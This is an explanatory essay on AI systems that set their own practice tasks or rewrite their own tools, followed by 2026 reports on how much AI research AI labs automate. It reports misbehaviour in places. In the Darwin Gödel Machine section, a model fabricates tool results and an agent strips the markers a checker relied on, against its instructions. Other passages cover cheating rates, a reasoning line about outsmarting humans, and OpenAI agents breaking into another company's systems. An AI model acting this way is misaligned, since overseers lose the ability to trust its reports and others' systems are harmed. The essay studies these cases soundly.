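Programs were setting their own practice goals years before large language models. In PowerPlay, which Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2013, a program repeatedly searches for the simplest problem it can't yet solve, together with a change to itself that lets it solve that problem and still solve the earlier ones. Other researchers built "autotelic" agents, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". Such an agent might control a simulated robot arm, choose the goal of putting one block on top of another, and practise until it succeeds. These systems chose their own practice tasks, but their designers still wrote the rule for which tasks were worth practising.

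### A model that sets its own exercises

AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining who won. A language model that invents a maths problem has no comparable way to check its answer, so it could easily train itself on wrong answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues avoided this by having a model invent problems about short computer programs, because running the program gives the right answer.

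There are three types of problem. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one:

- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input 5, and predicts the output, 11.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 11, and looks for an input that produces it.
- In induction, it sees a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program.

The same model writes the problems and solves them. As the proposer, it sees a few of its earlier problems and is told to write a different one. A code executor, which is ordinary software that runs Python programs, then runs the proposed program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use packages that could do damage, or give a different output the second time. The output of a valid program becomes the correct answer. The model then attempts the problem as the solver, and the executor checks its work. In abduction, any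 input that gives the right output counts as correct. In induction, the executor also tests the model's program on inputs that the model hasn't seen.

The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the solver's success rate over several attempts:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver makes eight attempts, a problem it solves once earns the proposer 0.875, and one it solves seven times earns 0.125. A problem it never solves earns nothing, since it may be far too hard to learn from. The reward therefore favours the hardest problems the solver can sometimes solve. The reward is a proxy for how much the model would learn from the problem, which the system doesn't measure.

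The training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had chosen. Most of the gain was in maths, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on programs. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion. The method worked less well on a Llama model, which gained 3.2 points from its own problems and 4.5 from problems that people had selected.

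Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed. These experiments used a different 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Full system | 46.8 |
| No reward for writing good problems | 45.4 |
| Proposer does not see earlier problems | 43.8 |
| Deduction problems only | 43.3 |

Without the proposer's reward, the model still wrote all its own problems and kept 5.6 of the 7 points it had gained. Practice on problems with reliable answers produced most of the improvement, and learning to choose good problems added little. The designers' decisions to use three types of problem and to show the proposer its earlier work mattered more. The model was free to choose its practice tasks, but only within those three types and under a reward that people wrote.

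One Llama model wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". A single sentence is weak evidence that a model has acquired a new final aim, but it shows that problems in a model's reasoning can go unnoticed when only its answers are checked.

R-Zero, a similar system, does without the code executor. One copy of the model, the challenger, writes questions, and another, the solver, answers each of them many times. The system treats the most common answer as correct. According to *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, the challenger's reward is

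reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

where *p* is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest when half of them match, so the challenger looks for questions that leave the solver unsure. This works for questions that no program can check, but it can also reinforce mistakes. Suppose the right answer is 15, and the solver says 12 in 60% of its attempts and 15 in the rest. The system will then train it to say 12 every time.

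### An agent that rewrites its own tools

When a model writes its own exercises, the training method stays the same. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead kept the language model fixed and let a coding agent rewrite its own harness. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but evaluates changes with benchmark tests instead of proofs.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains just one simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each cycle has four steps:

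1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model reads the records of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one improvement to its general coding ability.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts some benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

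1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves only 20% but has no children gets 0.047, so the system picks it about half as often as the first. This gives weak agents with unusual features a chance to produce better descendants. It helped, since the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their parents.

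Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot tests whether it can write programs in several languages. The system's SWE-bench score started at 20.0% and reached 50.0%. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The table compares the system with three reduced versions, using a smaller sample of Polyglot tasks.

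| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The improvements were ones a human engineer might make. The first agent could only view or overwrite whole files, while its descendants could view a few lines and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

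The comparison with the original agent comes close to the swap test described earlier, in which an old and a new improver start from the same place with the same budget. Agents that had already improved made better edits than the original agent, and 51% of their copies could still edit code, against 33% of the original agent's. This is better evidence of recursion than most studies offer. But the budgets were equal only in the number of cycles. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the run in which the original agent made every edit cost about $10,000.

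The benefit of the new harness also depends on the model inside it. When Zhang and colleagues moved the best SWE-bench agent to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. On Polyglot, the advantage almost disappeared with the newer model, at 36.8% compared with 35.6%.

The system set its own research goals on a small scale. For example, nobody told it to work on file editing rather than memory. But it could not choose to improve a skill other than coding, or change the benchmark or the rule for picking parents. Zhang and colleagues assume that a higher coding score makes an agent better at improving itself, which is plausible because editing an agent is a coding task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure for making changes.

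In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the system work on a different problem. The language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool and made up the results, including a list of passed tests. To catch this, the harness put markers around real tool calls, and a checker looked for copies of these markers in the model's own text. One agent reached a perfect score after two edits by removing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The checker could then no longer detect any results the model still made up. EURISKO's heuristic had similarly earned its high score by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Another agent reduced the problem without cheating but scored 1.67 out of 2, so it ranked below the one that cheated. Such cheating was more common when the agents could read the checker's code.

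### Training a model with no one in the loop

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that Live Science reported as an early step toward self-building AI. The agents went beyond the harness and post-trained a model with 30 billion parameters, meaning they trained it further after it had learned from general text. NVIDIA had set up a public competition in which everyone started from the same model and tried to make it better at logic puzzles, which require finding a hidden rule and applying it.

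In every round, eight identical agents started from the same code, which people had written and checked. One ran it without changes to show how much the results varied by chance. Each of the others explored a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of training data, and launched its own training runs. Another agent summarised the results and looked up the scores on the competition's leaderboard. A "meta agent" then wrote the policy for the next round, including what to try and what to give up on. It worked under a "constitution" that it could read but not edit.

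Shi and colleagues had first tried a team of specialists, with one agent each for data, training and evaluation. This failed because each agent built on the others' unfinished work, and untracked changes piled up until nobody could tell what had caused a result. Making every agent start again from the same code solved the problem.

The agents had an internal test that they could run as often as they liked, and the leaderboard as an outside check.

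| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The internal and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. The model was weakest on equation puzzles, so in round 3 the agents concentrated on those and raised its internal score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score rose sharply to a record, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. The agents also tried giving equation puzzles less weight in training. The internal score on those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score did not get worse. The model's weakness on equation puzzles was therefore not what limited its leaderboard score.

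The meta agent responded in round 4 by changing the assignment to allow, and ask for, changes that might lower the internal score as long as they improved the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle. The campaign finished with a score of 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries on June 1, 2026.

Shi and colleagues write that the loop "changed what counted as evidence". That is true of the internal test, but the constitution had already made the leaderboard the authority and required the meta agent to watch for a gap between the two scores. The agents chose a research direction that no person had specified and corrected a working measure that had become misleading, but they did not choose a new criterion of success. Without the leaderboard, round 3 would have looked like the best of the campaign, and the agents would have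 had good reason to continue in the same direction.

The result also comes from a single campaign, and its later gains were only 0.01 per round. Some of those gains could reflect adaptation to the leaderboard's particular puzzles, because the agents consulted it as they went. The same system later post-trained models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but no human entry existed at those sizes for comparison. The trained model also did not take over as the researcher for the next round, so the improvement was not recursive.

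Other agents are getting better at this work. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* reported better results than earlier autonomous post-training agents on all four small models it covered. In one comparison, its agent scored 35.66 overall, against 31.91 for the strongest earlier agent.

### Why self-directed loops stall or degrade

The leaderboard kept A-Evolve-Training on course because it came from outside the loop. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks what would happen without anything of this kind. He considers a closed system, in which an agent learns only from what it and its surroundings generate. An observer outside judges whether the agent is improving but can't tell it anything. He argues that such an agent can master any ability as long as three conditions hold:

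- Feedback: the signals inside the system must be informative and must stay in line with what the observer cares about.
- Coverage: the agent must keep meeting a broad enough range of experience.
- Scale: it must have enough computing power and memory.

Schaul expects computing power to keep growing, so he treats scale as a temporary problem and concentrates on the other two.

Good feedback is hard to ensure because learning can correct an agent's behaviour but not the feedback it learns from. None of the usual training signals for language models meets the condition. Predicting the next word of real text ties a model to the world but can't take it beyond what the text contains. Human ratings reflect what people want, but they come from outside, so the system is no longer closed. A reward model, which learns to imitate human ratings, can run inside the system, but an agent that trains against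 it for long enough may find bad answers that score well. R-Zero's majority vote has the same weakness, which Chen and colleagues call a "self-confirming loop" in their survey. They also cite studies in which language models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback mostly failed and sometimes made their answers worse.

Coverage can fail even if every answer is right. Model collapse is the loss of variety and quality that can occur when a model trains on its own output over many generations. Suppose 1% of the problems a model writes are about geometry, and the next version trains on a random 100 of all its problems. The chance that none of the 100 is about geometry is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next version gets no practice in geometry and is less likely to write geometry problems. Real training sets are far larger, but they can lose rarer topics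 in the same way. A closed system has no outside data to bring those topics back.

A proposer can also get high rewards from a narrow set of tasks. Suppose the model can multiply two long numbers correctly about once in eight attempts. Absolute Zero would give the proposer a reward of 0.875 for each such problem. As the solver improves, the proposer can make the numbers longer and keep getting the same reward. The problems are valid, the answers are correct and the difficulty is right, but the model gets better at little except multiplication. The reward doesn't favour variety, so Absolute Zero relied on showing the proposer examples of its earlier problems and telling it to write something different. Without those examples, the average score fell by 3 points, which Zhao and colleagues suspect was due to a loss of diversity.

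Schaul gives an example in which feedback is easy but coverage is hard. An agent writes mathematical proofs, and a proof checker decides whether they are valid. The observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The agent can invent smaller statements, prove them and use them as steps toward larger ones. The checker will catch every false proof, but it will accept valid proofs of useless statements as readily as proofs of statements that help prove the hypothesis. The agent therefore needs a way to judge which statements are worth proving, as AM did when its agenda filled with tasks of little interest.

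He proposes to solve this by having agents play many "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. No single game would have to capture everything the observer wants. A "meta-critic" would choose which games to play, and could judge a game after seeing what an agent learned from it. This makes evaluation easier, but the meta-critic would still be setting the agents' direction by choosing their games, and it could choose badly.

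### Letting the evaluator improve as well

An agent also stalls when it has nothing more to learn from a fixed test. In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a July 2026 announcement from the University of Cambridge, PhD student Alex Iacob describes this as a ceiling that the agent can't climb past. The title refers to a theory in biology that species must keep evolving to survive alongside other evolving species.

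Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, apply this idea to a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its archive contains both agents that do a task and agents that evaluate the results. For example, one agent writes a fix for a program and another reviews it. The search has several phases:

1. During a phase, one reviewer judges all the work, so that scores are comparable.
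2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival reviewers and tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known verdicts, such as fixes that real projects accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the phase, a rival replaces the reviewer only if it does better on the anchor.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, and the next phase begins.

The anchor limits how far the reviewer can drift. If each reviewer's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy on the anchor, a new reviewer can be at most 2η worse than the one it replaces. With a measurement error of 2 percentage points, a mistaken replacement could lower accuracy by up to 4 points.

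The researchers tested this on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They compared it with a search that used only the benchmark's fixed tests. Both searches ran the coding agent at low effort, meaning that the model reasoned relatively little before answering. The search that used only the tests stopped finding better agents, while the one with an evolving reviewer continued to improve. The table gives the share of new tasks that the best agents solved.

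| Reasoning effort | Ordinary harness | Fixed evaluator | Evolving reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At low effort, the evolved harness gained 13.3 points over the ordinary one. At high effort, the gain was 2.7 points, and the harness from the fixed-evaluator search was slightly worse than the ordinary one. Much of what the search found seems to substitute for letting the model think longer.

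DeepSWE has tests that show whether a program works, so the reviewer was only a second source of guidance. Iacob and colleagues also had AI agents write scientific papers, for which there are no such tests, and a panel of four AI reviewers judged them. With a similar amount of searching, the panel accepted 38.8% of the papers from the system with evolving reviewers and 21.8% from the system with a fixed one. One of the four reviewers came from the evolving system, and the strictest of the other three accepted 2% of that system's papers and 1% of the fixed system's. No human reviewed the papers, so it isn't clear how much better the evolving system's papers were as science.

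A reviewer that had developed under a fixed criterion was also biased toward AI-written papers, accepting them up to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI papers at similar rates, but was less accurate on the anchor than the biased one. The rule also treats every collected paper as deserving rejection, so if the writers became good enough to produce papers that deserved acceptance, it would train reviewers to reject those too.

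The Red Queen system addresses the problem of a fixed test, but it doesn't refute Schaul's argument, because people still control how the agent's criterion changes. They chose the examples and supplied the verdicts. The reviewer's test, rather than the agent's, now limits improvement. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed benchmark may limit how good the reviewers can get, which is one reason they added the rule about AI papers. *J-Zero* (2026) also develops a judge alongside a challenger and a solver, but it starts with no data, so it depends more heavily on the judge being right.

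### How far self-set goals carry improvement

The continuation claim is that self-set goals let improvement continue beyond the targets people thought of. The longest sequence of improvements in these experiments comes from AIDE², a system in which one agent repeatedly rewrites the code of another. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran it for eight days in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. It proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, the last at step 85, so it was still finding improvements near the end. The rewritten agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that people had developed over two years. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites.

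The gains also held outside the tasks that AIDE² used to select its rewrites. On four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the human-designed one. The rate of cheating on a separate set of programming tasks also fell, from 55% to 32%, although nobody had made this a goal. One likely reason is that the system selected agents by scores the agents never saw, so a trick that raised only the visible score did not help an agent get selected.

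Srikanth and colleagues then had one of the improved agents do the rewriting. It kept finding improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at finding them than the human-designed agent, and further runs were too expensive. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that research agents kept improving than that they became better at improving research agents.

Together, the experiments make a modest version of the continuation claim credible. A model can keep learning after it runs out of problems written by people, and a search can get past a point where it would have stalled with a fixed evaluator. But all of these runs lasted days or weeks, and the gains were finite. The most successful runs also had a check that the agent could not rewrite, such as a code executor, hidden test scores, a leaderboard or a set of human verdicts.

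No experiment here supports the stronger version, in which a system keeps improving after it has replaced every outside standard with its own. An experiment that could support it would be hard to design. If the criterion has changed too, a rising score is little evidence of improvement, so researchers would need an independent test, which would judge the system by a standard that people had chosen.

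How far a loop can go may depend less on who writes the tasks than on how difficult a task the evaluator can judge. A benchmark with 200 problems has a top score. A code executor or proof checker is also fixed but has no top score, because it can check harder programs and proofs for as long as someone or something supplies them. Human judgments of papers fall somewhere in between, and become unreliable when the work is too difficult for the judges. Self-set practice tasks should therefore extend progress furthest in programming and mathematics. Much of AI research consists of such work, but there is no comparable checker for deciding which research is worth doing.

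## 2026: Who chooses the research goals inside AI companies

People still make most of the decisions about which research is worth doing inside the large AI companies. The public knows this mainly from the companies' own statements. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all gave figures for how much of their research work AI does, and METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic.

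### The goal from people, the method from Claude

In its June essay, Anthropic divides building a model into engineering, such as writing code and running the training, and research, which includes deciding what experiments to run and interpreting the results. In engineering, people still supply the goal, but they can now describe the problem vaguely and leave the method to Claude. In research, Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It is much weaker at choosing goals in both kinds of work, and Anthropic identifies this as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor.

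One incident shows the division of labour. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Claude chose every step, but the crashes had already determined which problem to solve, and it was easy to tell whether they had stopped.

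Anthropic also has a test with a completely fixed goal. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs will become 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows rapid progress at a bounded task.

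Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic engineers' most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded. A task counts as open-ended here if the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, which doesn't mean that Claude picked the problem or decided what would count as solving it.

These numbers all measure things Claude does well. Anthropic's evidence that Claude is weak at choosing goals comes more from the experience of its staff, apart from a small comparison of next steps proposed by Claude and by researchers. One employee says humans are better at seeing the bigger picture and thinking beyond the immediate task.

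### The April study of weak supervisors

The most ambitious project in the essay is an April 2026 study that Anthropic calls its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. Claude investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This question matters for safety because people may one day have to train models more capable than themselves, and the weak model stands in for those people in such experiments.

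The task had a floor and a ceiling. The floor was how well the weak supervisor would do on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. A good method of supervision gets the strong model close to the ceiling although its teacher is weak. The score was the share of the gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

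For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would give 64.6%, and recovering 97% would give 79.4%.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The Claude agents then proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again. They recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. This shows that agents can make a great deal of progress on a research problem without anyone designing their experiments. But if the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents spent ten times as many hours on the problem. Nobody knows what the researchers would have achieved in ten weeks, so the comparison can't show that an hour of an agent's work was more productive than an hour of a person's.

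People chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, so on the ladder of goal setting they chose the research direction and the criterion, while the agents chose the next steps. Anthropic describes direction-setting as the only meaningful role a human played, which understates that role. A researcher could approach the question "Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?" in many ways. Someone had to turn it into a number between a floor and a ceiling before the agents could run experiments to raise that number.

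The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the kind the company deploys. The agents may have found methods that suited the models in the study, much as the agents in A-Evolve-Training raised their internal score on equation puzzles without doing much better on the leaderboard. Methods that people develop on small models can also fail on large ones, so this failure doesn't prove that the agents exploited the test. But the 97% figure measures only success at the task people scored, so it overstates the agents' progress on the problem that motivated the task.

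### A scale for how much of the work AI leads

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, offers a more systematic way to describe who does what. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, which economists use to study automation. Its entry for computer researchers is too vague to track AI research, so Epoch AI made its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI rated how far current AI automates each task from 0 to 5, and Anthropic uses the same scale with the labels AL0 to AL5.

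| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Helps now and then, for example by looking things up | Work much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
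| AL5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research and that a list of today's tasks would miss.

In September, Anthropic applied the scale to its own research. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, meaning that this share had reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

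According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level of AI contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

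A lenient rater would matter most near the boundary between two levels. If a third of the tasks were just short of AL4, a modest improvement in Claude or a slightly looser definition of "high-level request" would move them all to AL4 at once. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may therefore exaggerate how suddenly the work changed.

The zero at AL5 is more relevant to the question of self-set goals than the 26%. Work at AL4 starts with a request from a person, so Claude could reach AL4 on every research task while people still chose every goal. The AI would find its own problems only at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at that level would identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

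Choosing a research direction is itself a task on Epoch AI's list. If a manager asked Claude to plan the next quarter's research and approved the plan with a few changes, Claude would be at AL4 for that task and would have chosen most of the direction. A separate rating for the "decide" category would therefore be much better evidence about goal setting than the total.

### OpenAI's intern and its planned researcher

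OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) gives something close to such a breakdown. It uses Epoch AI's categories to sort the text that OpenAI researchers' coding agents produced. The amount of text grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

The amount of text is a poor measure of decisions, though, because abandoning a project takes one sentence and carrying one out takes thousands of lines of code. Planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's plain description of its practice is better evidence. According to that description, people choose what the research should focus on, pick which ideas and findings to follow up, and decide whether to expand, halt or release a system. They made one such decision in the summer, when they paused reinforcement learning on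 the company's latest models intended for deployment after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The post also reports on two milestones. The first is an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set a deadline of September 2026 for this milestone and concluded from its own measurements that it had met it. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

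The second milestone is an "automated AI researcher", planned for March 2028. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, writes that this system could set its own research questions and would need less human input, but doesn't quote anyone at OpenAI for the claim. OpenAI's post describes a system that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. It doesn't say who would pick the research questions or that the system would need less human input.

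The guess may still be reasonable, since people usually expect a researcher to have more say than an intern over what to study. But a supervised system could either propose questions for people to approve or work through a list that people had written, and it would set the research direction only in the first case. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a separate post that the core challenge is to automate research while keeping people "a part of the continued improvement process". The plan for 2028 is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI intends to hand over the choice of goals.

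According to the post, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the figure measures how heavily researchers use agents, not how much research the agents complete. A researcher who leaves four agents running for six hours has used 24 hours, or three agent-workdays, even if three of the agents produce nothing useful. Kahn also misreads this figure, describing it as more than three days of "research output". The heavy use is recent, since total agent time was still below human time before June.

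OpenAI itself is cautious about such measures. For example, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI adds that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

### Whether research has become faster

A company could hand most of its work to agents without making faster progress. Google DeepMind described roughly this situation in October 2026. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, though about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed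 to more computing power and organisational investment.

The two companies counted different things, so Google DeepMind may not be as far behind Anthropic as that last figure suggests. A task can count as AL4 even if a person steered Claude by correcting its course halfway through. Some of the 88% might therefore be work that Anthropic would describe as led by AI.

METR found a different trend at Anthropic, which was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This is the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. The table gives this estimate and some of the others, taken from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic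 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
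| An earlier figure from Anthropic, without its newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |

METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate improvement in abilities that are harder to measure. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

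A doubling was more than some informed people had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but considers this estimate very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, for example, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic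 co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

If METR is right, Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while people were still choosing the research goals. This fits the growth models, in which handing AI another 5% of the work would raise a doubled pace only to about 2.1 times the original.

#### Staff estimates and missing evidence

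Anthropic's employees report far larger effects. In a March poll of 130 of them, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, the estimate for the best internal model was around 12 times in informal Slack polls. METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain can differ from the company's. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run.

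Some outsiders thought even the earlier figure was too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI's help was worth about as much as staff working 1.55 times as fast. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

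Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that the information is commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster.

The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public account had differed from its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2, which is its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration". Its private central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the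 private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

#### Two companies, two trends

The contrast between Google DeepMind and Anthropic could be real, since their researchers may use AI differently or one company may have better models for this work. But each company measured itself on its own index, and Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when its unreleased models are included.

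A steady rate of progress also doesn't show that AI contributed nothing. Improvements usually get harder to find, so a lab needs more and more research effort just to keep its pace, and AI may be providing some of it. This could reconcile Google DeepMind's October report with a later interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, which The News International covered in November in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, using the term in its broad sense of AI helping to build its successors. He may also have had newer models in mind. His remark is an executive's judgement, while the October report drew on an index.

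### Whether progress compounds if people keep choosing the goals

Anthropic considers the objection to its own evidence that the work humans still do may matter most. Without good judgement about which problems to tackle, Claude would be a capable assistant but could not drive progress by itself.

Its first answer is that AI rarely advances through great new ideas. Ideas that change the field, such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. This plausibly describes most days in a lab, but it is a less convincing reason to discount judgement, because researchers also have to choose what to scale up and which of many faults to fix, and a good choice can save months of routine work.

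In the second answer, Claude may never develop good research taste. Setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, so if people spend most of their time on it and Claude does the rest, each person can direct far more research than before. Anthropic concludes that even this conservative reading implies "compounding acceleration".

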